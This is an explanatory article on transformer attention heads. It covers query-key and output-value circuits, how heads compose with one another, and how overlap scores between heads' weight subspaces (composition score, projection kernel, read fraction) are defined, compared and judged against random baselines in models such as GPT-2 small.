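# Query-key and output-value circuits in attention heads: which of them routes information, and what weight matrices can show

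## What do the query-key and output-value parts of an attention head do?

An attention head is part of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment in a text, and only attention heads move information between these vectors. Each head has four learned weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from those positions and what it adds at the current one.

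Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the equations for attention to separate these two jobs, and named the two parts the query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) circuits. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have relied on the split ever since. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, adopt the common description that QK captures where information comes from and OV captures what moves. The equations make it less obvious than this description suggests which circuit does the routing, if routing means determining which earlier information reaches a given token.

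### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector of dimension d at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, d is 768, and each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The scores at the final position give the probabilities for the next token.

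Most layers also contain a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP. It processes each position separately, so it can transform information already at a position but cannot move information between positions.

Every component adds its output to the vector at a given position, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs at that position. A later head therefore reads all of these contributions at once.

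### One head, step by step

Write x_j for the residual-stream vector at position j just before some layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full equations for a head in that layer. With column vectors, the head updates position i as follows:

1. It forms a query at position i, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key at every position j up to and including i, k_j = W_K x_j.
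2. It scores each position by a dot product, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head, where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. It applies the softmax function, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), with m running over the positions up to i. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one. They are the attention pattern.
4. It forms a value at each of those positions, v_j = W_V x_j, and averages the values with the attention pattern as weights.
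5. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result, h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j, to the residual stream at position i.

The query, key and value matrices each have d_head rows and d columns, and the output matrix has d rows and d_head columns. In GPT-2 small, d is 768 and d_head is 64, so a head first compresses each input vector into 64-dimensional query, key and value vectors.

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Writing out the dot product in step 2 gives q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so the query and key weights affect the score only through their product. The value and output weights likewise affect the result only through theirs. Elhage and colleagues therefore define

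W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V,

and with these two matrices the whole head fits on two lines:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

One could double every query weight and halve every key weight, and the head would behave exactly as before. (Ferrando and colleagues use row vectors, so in their text the same products appear in reverse order.)

W_QK and W_OV are both d × d matrices, with 589,824 entries each in GPT-2 small. But their rank is at most d_head, which is 64 in that model, because each factors through a space of that dimension. Each head can therefore use only a small set of directions in the residual stream. Its write subspace consists of the directions that W_O can write to, and its three read subspaces consist of the directions that W_Q, W_K and W_V respond to. The head doesn't carry any part of x_j outside the value read subspace to other positions, however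 much attention position j receives.

The QK matrix selects which positions the head reads from. The OV matrix passes on at most 64 dimensions of the chosen position's vector and discards the other 704. Both matrices therefore help determine which earlier information reaches the current position.

### What separates, and at what price

Once the attention pattern is fixed, the head is linear in its values. Doubling x_j in the second equation while holding A constant doubles what position j contributes, and contributions from different positions add. The nonlinearity within a head is in the softmax. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers and normalization is set aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

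The separation limits what a single head can express. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK matrix matches the current token, "in" or "at", with the earlier token "keep". Its OV matrix turns "keep" into higher logits for "mind" and "bay". The OV matrix has no access to the current token, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models, which is decent evidence that the factored description matches what such models compute.

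To read a first-layer head in terms of tokens, researchers multiply W_QK by the embedding matrix on both sides, and W_OV by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other. This produces two tables, each with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries, so researchers mostly summarize the tables or search for the largest values.

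Real models complicate the algebra a little. They normalize the residual-stream vector before each head reads it, which rescales every contribution by a factor that depends on the input. Many recent models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so W_QK alone does not determine the score in those models. Leaving out the rotation may be harmless for some heads. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) omit it from their equations in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* and report that removing it largely preserved the attention of the heads they studied.

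### A three-token example

This example uses a head with d = d_head = 2 and omits the √d_head scaling to keep the numbers round. The residual-stream vectors are x_1 = (1, 0), x_2 = (0, 1) and x_3 = (−1, −1). The head is updating position 3, where its query is q_3 = (4, 0). W_K, W_V and W_O are all the identity matrix, so the keys and values equal the residual-stream vectors, and the output equals the weighted average of the values.

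The scores are 4, 0 and −4. Their exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 0.018, and dividing each by their total, 55.6, gives attention weights of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. The output is about (0.98, 0.02), a nearly perfect copy of token 1.

We can change this head in two separate ways. The first change replaces W_K with a matrix that swaps the two coordinates, so that k_1 = (0, 1) and k_2 = (1, 0). The second leaves W_K as it was and replaces W_V with the same swap matrix, so that v_1 = (0, 1) and v_2 = (1, 0).

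| | Attention on tokens 1, 2, 3 | Value of token 1 | Value of token 2 | Output at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.98, 0.02) |
| Keys changed | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.02, 0.98) |
| Values changed | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.02, 0.98) |

Changing the keys moves the head's attention to token 2, which the head then copies. Changing the values instead leaves attention on token 1 but alters the content the head copies from it. The head's output is identical in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether the query-key or output-value part was responsible. The rest of the model receives only this output from the head, so it also behaves the same way.

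Telling the cases apart requires an intervention. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with its value from another run, then lets the rest of the computation continue. The change in the output measures how much that activation mattered.

Patching the head's whole output would restore the original result in both altered cases, so it would not distinguish them. A pattern-only patch, which replaces the attention pattern and keeps the values, does distinguish them. Inserting the original pattern (0.98, 0.02, 0.00) into the run with changed keys restores the output (0.98, 0.02). Inserting it into the run with changed values has no effect, because that run already has the original pattern. A value-only patch restores the output only in the run with changed values. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a paper on transformers that pass their input through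 the same layers repeatedly, uses a compact notation for these patches, with α for the pattern and V for the values. A pattern-only patch from run 1 changes the head's result in run 2 from α₂V₂ to α₁V₂, and a patch of the full output changes it to α₁V₁.

### How one head feeds another

In the example, the weights were changed by hand, but a trained model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Any difference in what a head does across prompts must therefore come from its input, as Sun and colleagues point out about the heads they study. That input includes the output of earlier heads.

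Suppose head a, in an earlier layer than head b, attends to position m and adds W_OV^a x_m, scaled by its attention weight, to the residual stream at some later position. Head b can use this contribution in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition.

- **K-composition.** Head a wrote at a position j that b might attend to. The score x_iᵀ W_QK^b x_j then contains the term x_iᵀ W_QK^b W_OV^a x_m, so how well position j matches the query depends on something that came from position m. The matrix for this route is W_QK^b W_OV^a.
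- **Q-composition.** Head a wrote at the position i from which b attends, so the contribution enters b's query and alters what b matches against. The matrix is (W_QK^b)ᵀ W_OV^a. The transpose appears because the contribution now stands on the left of W_QK^b in the score.
- **V-composition.** Head a wrote at position j and b copies the contribution onward. The matrix is W_OV^b W_OV^a.

In V-composition, head b moves information that head a has already moved, so the pair acts like one additional "virtual" head with attention pattern A^b A^a and output-value matrix W_OV^b W_OV^a. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced this way because a's contribution passes through b's softmax. They let b take account of the context around the tokens it compares, whereas a first-layer head can use only the tokens' own embeddings and positions. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier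 occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it.

According to *formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two heads can communicate only to the extent that the subspace the earlier one writes to overlaps with a subspace the later one reads from. Each of those subspaces takes up a twelfth of the residual stream's dimensions in GPT-2 small, and Elhage and colleagues say the fraction can be as low as a hundredth in other models, so two heads can easily have little or no overlap. If no heads communicated, a deep attention-only model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each pair has three possible routes for communication.

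### Two questions about routing

"Which part of a head routes information?" can now mean two things.

The within-head question is whether a head behaves differently on two prompts because its attention moved or because the values at the attended positions changed. This was the question in the three-token example, and pattern-only and value-only patches are the natural way to answer it.

The between-heads question is whether an earlier head's output influences a later head through the later head's queries, its keys or its values.

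Weights bear directly on how heads connect to each other, because the three composition matrices are products of weights that anyone with the model file can compute without choosing a prompt. Yamagiwa and colleagues give this as the main attraction of working from weights, since findings from particular inputs depend on those inputs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measured how strongly ten later heads were coupled to a core pair of earlier heads, then compared that coupling with the alignment between what the core writes and what each later head reads. Alignment with the query weights tracked the measured coupling closely (a rank correlation of 0.82), while alignment with the key and value weights did not track it at all. The sample was small, and showing that the query alignment was meaningful required a measurement on the running model.

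Weights give only indirect evidence on the within-head question. A large overlap between an earlier head's write subspace and a later head's key read subspace shows that the earlier head could change where the later one attends. Whether it does so on a given prompt depends on what it writes there and how large the competing scores are in the softmax. The same output may also overlap with the later head's value read subspace, in which case it can change both where that head attends and what information it moves. Even if a patch shows that attention moved, an earlier head may not be the cause, because an MLP or the token embeddings could also have moved it.

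The literature does not always distinguish routing within a head from routing between heads. Sun and colleagues, who study why a persuasive passage makes a model switch its answer to a multiple-choice question, use "attention routing" in the within-head sense, for a head's shift from one answer option to another. They also describe an "option-routing feature", which involves routing between heads because it is a direction in the residual stream that earlier heads write to and the later head's keys read. The "router heads" of Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, fit the within-head sense. When the experimenters redirected these heads' attention to another position, the model's answer tended to follow. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, credits Q- and K-composition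 with "attention routing" and V-composition with information transfer. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) gives the word another meaning, a phase in which a one-layer model uses an OV matrix to project its operands into the right output subspace.

Once two heads are involved, routing can depend on both QK and OV weights. The matrix for K-composition, W_QK^b W_OV^a, has one factor of each kind. The query-key weights of the later head, b, can respond only to a signal in the residual stream, and the output-value weights of the earlier head, a, put that signal there.

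## How is the overlap between two heads' weights scored?

GPT-2 small has 28,512 composition matrices, one for each route from an earlier head a to a later head b, so researchers summarize each matrix with a single number. Different scores can rank the same pairs of heads in opposite orders, mainly because some give strong directions more weight and others treat all directions alike.

### The composition score

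Most of these scores use the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, ‖A‖_F = √(Σ a_ij²), so the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has norm 5. Yamagiwa and colleagues interpret ‖A‖_F as the root-mean-square length of the output Ax when the inputs x are random vectors with no preferred direction, scaled so that each coordinate has an average square of 1.

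Elhage and colleagues divide the norm of each composition matrix by the norms of its two factors:

- **Queries:** ‖(W_QK^b)ᵀ W_OV^a‖_F / (‖W_QK^b‖_F ‖W_OV^a‖_F)
- **Keys:** ‖W_QK^b W_OV^a‖_F / (‖W_QK^b‖_F ‖W_OV^a‖_F)
- **Values:** ‖W_OV^b W_OV^a‖_F / (‖W_OV^b‖_F ‖W_OV^a‖_F)

Later papers call this ratio the composition score. It lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying either matrix by a constant leaves it unchanged. It equals 0 only if head b reads nothing that head a writes. Unrelated heads still score above 0, so Elhage and colleagues by default subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. (Their published composition diagram contained an error, which they traced to a bug in their own code for low-rank matrices and later corrected. The formula itself was fine.)

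The singular value decomposition shows what the composition score responds to. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. Each piece reads the input along a unit vector v_i, multiplies the result by a strength σ_i, the singular value, and writes it along a unit vector u_i. The v_i are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the u_i. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values. If v_i^b are the directions that head b's matrix reads and u_j^a are the directions that head a writes, the squared composition score is

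CS² = Σ_i Σ_j (σ_i^b)² (σ_j^a)² (v_i^b · u_j^a)² / [Σ_i (σ_i^b)² × Σ_j (σ_j^a)²].

This is a weighted average of squared cosines, one for each pairing of a direction that b reads with a direction that a writes. In GPT-2 small, each pair of heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such pairings. The weights are products of squared singular values, so a direction ten times as strong counts a hundred times as much. When Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the 4,096 terms for the highest-scoring pairs of heads, the largest ten to a hundred usually accounted for most of the score.

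A high score therefore requires concentrated weights as well as aligned ones. Suppose b reads exactly the 64 directions that a writes, and all the singular values are equal. The squared cosines then sum to 64, their average is 1/64, and the composition score is only 0.125. Two heads that share one dominant direction and nothing else can score close to 1.

A simpler score uses only the matrix with which head a writes to the residual stream and the matrix with which head b reads from it. For queries, the score is ‖W_Q^b W_O^a‖_F / (‖W_Q^b‖_F ‖W_O^a‖_F). For keys and values, W_K^b and W_V^b replace W_Q^b. Yamagiwa and colleagues include this score as a baseline. Unlike the full query score, it doesn't depend on b's key weights or a's value weights.

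The simpler form also suits models that rotate queries and keys by position. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, note that this rotation prevents a clean calculation of W_QK. They suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately, but did not try it. The rotation preserves lengths and acts after W_Q and W_K have compressed the residual-stream vector, so it does not change the norms in the simpler score or the read subspaces.

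A drawback of the simple score is that it depends on how W_QK is divided into a query matrix and a key matrix, which is partly arbitrary. For example, suppose a head's first query coordinate reads direction e1 with strength 10 and its second reads e3 with strength 1. An earlier head that writes only e1 gets a simple score of 10/√101, or 0.995. Dividing the first query coordinate by ten and multiplying the first key coordinate by ten leaves every query-key dot product, and therefore the head's attention, unchanged, but the simple score falls to 1/√2, or 0.71. The full composition score stays the same because W_QK has not changed.

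### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues discard the singular values and compare only the subspaces, using principal angles. Given two subspaces of the same dimension m, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. Each later angle, up to the mth, is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0, and their second is the ordinary angle between the planes.

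The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles:

PK = cos²θ_1 + … + cos²θ_m.

The projection kernel runs from 0, for perpendicular subspaces, to m, the dimension of each subspace, for identical ones. Two planes that meet along a line at 60 degrees have a projection kernel of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If both subspaces are spanned by vectors from the same orthonormal basis, the projection kernel is the number of basis vectors they share, so it is natural to think of it as a count of shared dimensions.

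Let U_a be a matrix whose columns form an orthonormal basis for a's write subspace, and U_b the same for one of b's read subspaces. The cosines of all the principal angles are the singular values of U_aᵀU_b, a 64 × 64 matrix in GPT-2 small. PK is the sum of the squared cosines, so PK = ‖U_aᵀU_b‖_F².

There is also an exact link to the composition score. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto a subspace, keeping the part inside and removing the rest. It has m singular values equal to 1 and the others equal to 0, so its Frobenius norm is √m. The squared norm of the product P_bP_a is the projection kernel. Putting these into the composition score gives CS(P_b, P_a) = √PK / m, or

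PK = (m × CS(P_b, P_a))².

Setting every nonzero singular value to 1 turns the composition score into the projection kernel, up to a rescaling. The projection kernel is the unweighted sum of the same 4,096 squared cosines for which the composition score takes a weighted average. *Flag Varieties* (2026) compares the query subspaces of heads in the same layer and divides this sum by the head dimension to get a measure between 0 and 1.

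Rescaling query and key coordinates changes the simpler composition score but not the projection kernel, because the kernel depends only on subspaces. However, the kernel counts a direction with a tiny singular value as much as the head's strongest direction.

### Scores for the top directions and for a known feature

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, studied how a two-layer transformer with one head per layer learns to copy repeated sequences. They take the ten directions that the first head's W_OV writes most strongly and the ten that the second head's keys read most strongly, according to its W_QK. Their subspace matching score is the largest singular value of UᵀV, where the columns of U and V are these two sets of directions. This equals the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces.

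A single shared direction gives a perfect score of 1, so the score cannot distinguish heads that share one direction from heads that share ten. Song and colleagues report that an average similarity gave comparable results in their model. The cutoff at ten is also somewhat fragile, because if the tenth and eleventh singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can change which direction is included.

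They also compute a diagonal score for the matrix W_QK W_OV, the mean of its diagonal entries minus the mean of all its entries, divided by the standard deviation of all its entries. It is large when the product resembles a positive multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, which means that the later head's queries match the vector that the earlier head copied. This score has a sign, whereas the others square everything and so give the same result for an earlier head that raises a later head's attention and one that lowers it by the same amount.

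Sometimes a researcher already knows which direction carries a feature and wants to know whether a head reads it. The read fraction covers this case. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the chosen subspace, which may have only one dimension, and let W be the head's query, key or value matrix. The read fraction is

‖WU‖_F² / ‖W‖_F²,

the share of the matrix's squared norm that lies in the subspace. It is 1 if the head reads nothing outside the subspace and 0 if it reads nothing inside. Comparing the fractions for W_Q, W_K and W_V shows through which of the three the feature could enter. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio, a "trace share" tr(UᵀGU)/tr(G), which equals the read fraction when G = WᵀW. The alignment measure in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* is a close relative.

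The read fraction keeps the reader's singular values and gives every direction in the chosen subspace the same weight. Like the simpler composition score, it can change even when the head's behavior does not. In the rescaling example, the fraction of W_Q that reads e1 drops from 0.99 to 0.50 although the head behaves the same. Replacing W_Q with W_QKᵀ, and W_K with W_QK, avoids this problem in models without rotation.

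Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to what a head writes, by calculating how much of the squared norm of an earlier head's output map lies along the direction that a later head's keys read.

### Two readers of the same head

In a small example, an earlier head writes direction e1 with strength 10 and e2 with strength 1. Reader one reads e1 with strength 10 and e3 with strength 1. Reader two reads e2 with strength 10 and e1 with strength 1.

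All three matrices have norm √(10² + 1²) = √101. For reader one, only e1 gets through, with strength 10 × 10 = 100, so the composition score is 100/101 = 0.99. For reader two, e1 gets through with strength 10 × 1 and e2 with strength 1 × 10, so the norm of the product is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 and the score is 14.1/101 = 0.14.

| | Reader one | Reader two |
|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.99 | 0.14 |
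| Projection kernel (maximum 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Subspace matching, top two directions | 1 | 1 |
| Subspace matching, top direction only | 1 | 0 |
| Read fraction for e1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Read fraction for e2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Read fraction for e1 and e2 together | 0.99 | 1 |

Whether reader one or reader two is "more connected" to the earlier head depends on what one wants to know. If the earlier head's inputs have no preferred direction, about 99 percent of the squared length of its output lies along e1. Reader one responds strongly to almost all of that, so the composition score is a sensible measure of how well the bulk of the output gets through. But reader one does not respond to e2 at all. If the earlier head encodes a person's name along e1 and the name's position in the sentence along e2, only reader two can receive the position. The projection kernel is therefore the better guide to which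 contents could pass between the heads at all. If e2 is already known to carry the position, the read fraction for e2 shows directly whether a reader can receive it.

None of these numbers measures the absolute size of an effect. Shrinking a reader's W_QK by a factor of a thousand would leave the table unchanged, even though the head's attention would then barely depend on its input.

In trained models, the choice of score matters most for the highest-ranked head pairs. Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 between the composition score and the projection kernel. Among pairs in the top 3 percent on either score, the correlations were −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values. Some of that drop comes from the selection itself, since choosing pairs that are high on at least one score lowers the correlation. But researchers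 who scan weights mostly look at the top of the list, where the two scores give quite different heads.

### Should strong directions count for more?

The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* lists axioms that any measure of composition should satisfy. Let A be the earlier head's matrix and B the later one's.

1. The score is 1 exactly when B maps no nonzero output of A to zero.
2. The score is 0 exactly when B maps every output of A to zero.
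3. The score varies smoothly, and it rises as the overlap grows.

The post then gave a formula for the ideal case, 1 minus the fraction of A's output dimensions that B maps to zero. Under this formula, reader one scores 1/2 and reader two scores 1, the same order as under the projection kernel. The composition score satisfies the second axiom but violates the first, because reader two scores only 0.14 even though it reads everything the earlier head writes.

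The first axiom is useless for real weights, as the post acknowledged. In GPT-2 small, a head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and each reading matrix ignores a 704-dimensional subspace. Since 64 + 704 equals 768, the dimension of the residual stream, two such subspaces generally have no nonzero vector in common, even if they are random. Nearly every pair of heads would therefore score 1. A usable score has to measure degrees of overlap, and whoever defines it has to decide whether strength counts toward the degree.

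Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed keeping the singular values but changing the denominator. They divide ‖BA‖_F by the largest norm the product could have given the singular values of B and A, which is √(Σ_i (σ_i^B σ_i^A)²) with both lists in descending order. Two heads that share all 64 directions with equal strength now score 1 instead of 0.125. Reader two still scores 0.14, because its strongest directions are the earlier head's weakest. This seems a clear improvement if the score should reflect strength.

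Yamagiwa and colleagues don't want it to count. Their main objection to the composition score is that a few dominant directions can hide the overlap between the rest of the two subspaces, as happens with reader two. They also note that inserting an invertible matrix M and its inverse between the two factors, turning BA into (BM)(M⁻¹A), leaves the product unchanged but generally changes the score. This is no reason to prefer the projection kernel, because M generally changes the angles between the subspaces too, and both scores are invariant only to rotations.

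Scaling a matrix does not change the composition score, because doubling the matrix doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The score is still correlated with size. In GPT-2 small, the norms of OV matrices grow with depth, and the composition score for values tends to be lower where its denominator is larger (a rank correlation of −0.39). This is probably because heads with large norms also differ in how they distribute their strength or in which directions they use. A stronger objection comes from Yamagiwa and colleagues, who report that the score changes substantially under standard preprocessing, which rewrites a model's weights without changing its output.

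One reason to keep singular values is that weak directions may be left over from random initialization. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post, compares the spectra of GPT-2 heads with those of random matrices. Some heads have a few singular values well outside the random range, which the post interprets as directions that training has reinforced. The rest look much as they would at random initialization, but the projection kernel gives their directions the same weight as the reinforced ones. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), two tokens exchange information through a head only when they activate matching singular vectors of the head's QK and OV matrices and the corresponding singular values are all large enough, so a direction with a negligible singular value carries almost no information, whatever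 its angle.

The direction with the largest singular value doesn't necessarily carry the signal one is looking for. Merullo and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, several "inhibition heads" make a later "mover head" attend less to the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", which averaged about 0.7 in the intact model. They then reduced each inhibition head to one of its 64 singular components. The difference was still 0.3 when they kept the components with the highest composition scores with the mover head, but only 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values.

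That is a serious problem for scores that weight the earlier head's directions by strength. Merullo and colleagues found that head pairs known to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. Scoring the components one at a time worked much better. One component of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. They found outliers this way for query and value composition, but not for the key composition they examined.

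Splitting the earlier head into components may help because it removes their strengths from the score. For a single component σ u vᵀ, σ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving ‖Bu‖ / ‖B‖_F, the square root of the read fraction of B for the direction u. Merullo and colleagues therefore dropped the singular values of the writing head but kept those of the reading head. Their results support this choice better than keeping or dropping both sets, though they come mostly from one well-studied circuit in one small model.

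*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also distinguishes how useful a singular direction is from how large its singular value is. It splits a head's attention score into 64 contributions, one for each singular component of the QK matrix, and finds that when the head attends strongly, a few of them add up to nearly the whole score. This happens because the residual-stream vectors on those inputs line up with only a few of the components, not because the remaining singular values are small. When the head is not attending strongly, it uses a completely different set of components.

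How much a direction matters depends on the model's activations along it, which can't be determined from singular values alone. Interpreting the Frobenius norm as an average output length assumes that inputs have no preferred direction, but Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that real activations are strongly uneven. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this with a data-weighted score. The unweighted version compares two heads' reading matrices through M = WᵀW, using the ratio tr(M_aM_b) / (‖M_a‖_F ‖M_b‖_F), which is 1 when the two matrices read the same directions with the same relative strengths. The data-weighted version first multiplies each W by the main directions of recorded activations, scaled by how much the activations vary along them. Directions with more variation then count for more, but the score also depends on the input text.

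## What should an overlap score be compared with?

To interpret an overlap score, one has to know what it would be if the two heads were unrelated. The usual reference point is the random-subspace baseline, the expected score after replacing one of the two subspaces with a randomly oriented one of the same dimension. In GPT-2 small, chance alone would give two unrelated heads a projection kernel of about 5.3, which could be mistaken for five shared dimensions, and a composition score of about 0.04, which looks like almost no overlap.

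This baseline depends on the dimensions involved. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares small subspaces in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions, where the principal angles between random subspaces average 88.7 degrees. In GPT-2 small, where each head uses 64 of 768 dimensions, the average is about 76 degrees and the smallest angle is typically about 57. An average of 76 degrees is therefore expected by chance in GPT-2 small, but would show far more overlap than chance in the 4,000-dimensional case.

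### What chance produces

All the expected values follow from the fact that the matrix P projecting onto a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has average (k/d)I, if every orientation is equally likely. Under that condition, the average of P is the same in every direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. A projection onto k dimensions always has trace k, and cI has trace cd, so c = k/d.

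The **read fraction** is tr(WPWᵀ) / ‖W‖_F². Substituting the average projector for P gives k/d for any W. In GPT-2 small, this is 64/768, or 0.083, for a 64-dimensional subspace and 1/768, or 0.0013, for a single direction.

The single-direction case shows that the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages 1/d. The squared composition score is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it also averages 1/d, whatever the singular values. The composition score expected by chance is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

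The projection kernel adds up d_head² squared cosines. For random subspaces, each averages 1/d, so the kernel's expected value is d_head²/d = 4,096/768 = 5.33. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare this to putting a red ball in each of 64 boxes chosen at random from 768, then doing the same with blue balls. On average, 5.33 boxes will contain both colors.

The analogy works only for the average. The number of two-colored boxes would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.1, whereas the kernel barely varies at all. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive its variance for subspaces of dimension m,

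Var(PK) = 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2)),

which gives a standard deviation of 0.108 in GPT-2 small. They also simulated 100,000 random pairs and found a good match to a normal distribution with this mean and variance. The kernel is so stable because it sums 4,096 small terms that are almost independent of each other.

### A significant overlap can be tiny

The standard deviation is only 0.108, so almost any departure from chance is statistically significant. Suppose two heads' 64-dimensional subspaces share exactly one direction and are otherwise randomly oriented. The shared direction adds 1 to the kernel, and the remaining 63 dimensions of each subspace add 63²/767 = 5.17 on average. The total of 6.17 is nearly eight standard deviations above chance.

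The size of an excess is worth reporting along with its significance. In this example, the kernel is 1.16 times its chance value. Another option is to divide the excess by its largest possible value, (PK − 5.33) / (64 − 5.33), which gives 1.4 percent.

A small excess can matter, since a single shared direction may carry the signal that the later head depends on. But a kernel of 6.17 could also come from a slight tilt of all 64 directions toward each other, which would be much less interesting. The largest cosine distinguishes the two cases, because it is 1 if the heads share a direction exactly and typically only about 0.54 for random 64-dimensional subspaces.

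### Concentrated weights widen the range of chance scores

The singular values don't affect the average squared composition score, but they strongly affect how much it varies. In the simplest case, an earlier head, or one component of it, writes a single random direction u. The squared score is then the read fraction of the later head's matrix for u. This equals Σ w_i c_i², where c_i is the cosine between u and the i-th direction the later head reads, and w_i is that direction's share of the matrix's squared norm.

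For a random u, each c_i² has mean 1/d and variance of about 2/d², and the terms are nearly independent. The variance of the sum is therefore about (2/d²) Σ w_i². Taking the square root and dividing by the mean gives a relative spread of

√(2 Σ w_i²) = √(2/r), where r = 1 / Σ w_i² = (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴.

The number r is an effective rank. It equals 64 if a head reads 64 directions with equal strength, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates.

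The relative spread is about 18 percent at an effective rank of 64, 50 percent at 8 and 141 percent at 1. If a head reads 64 directions equally, a score of twice the chance level is strong evidence, because fewer than one random direction in 100,000 would score as high. If the head reads only eight directions equally, about 4 percent of random directions would score as high, and if it reads only one, about 16 percent would.

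The same reasoning applies to two full matrices. The relative standard deviation of the squared composition score is about √(2/(r_a r_b)), where r_a and r_b are the effective ranks of the two heads' matrices. A composition score of 0.043 is 20 percent above chance, so its square is 44 percent above. That excess is 20 standard deviations if both effective ranks are 64, but 2.5 if both are 8.

For their diagram of a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract the mean score of 64 pairs of matrices with normally distributed entries. This removes the offset, but pairs with concentrated weights can still reach the top of a ranking more easily by chance. A better baseline applies many random rotations R to the earlier head's output and recomputes the score, ‖B R A‖_F / (‖B‖_F ‖A‖_F), for each one. Each rotation preserves both matrices' singular values and changes only their relative orientation.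 For the projection kernel, which ignores singular values, this is the same as the ordinary random-subspace baseline.

### Trained heads overlap even without a connection

The calculation so far assumes that unconnected heads have random orientations, but in trained models they don't. The comparison of query subspaces within a layer in *Flag Varieties* is a clear example. Heads in the same layer can't feed one another, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. The table shows the kernel as a share of its maximum, averaged over all pairs of heads in a layer. If the orientations were random, the expected share would be d_head/d.

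| Model | Chance value | Average overlap | Layers above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.083 | 0.188 | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.063 | 0.147 | 24 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 16 of 16 |

In GPT-2 small the overlap rises from 0.149 in the first layer to about 0.23 in the last two. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, the overlap does not rise steadily, but it is at least twice the chance value in every layer.

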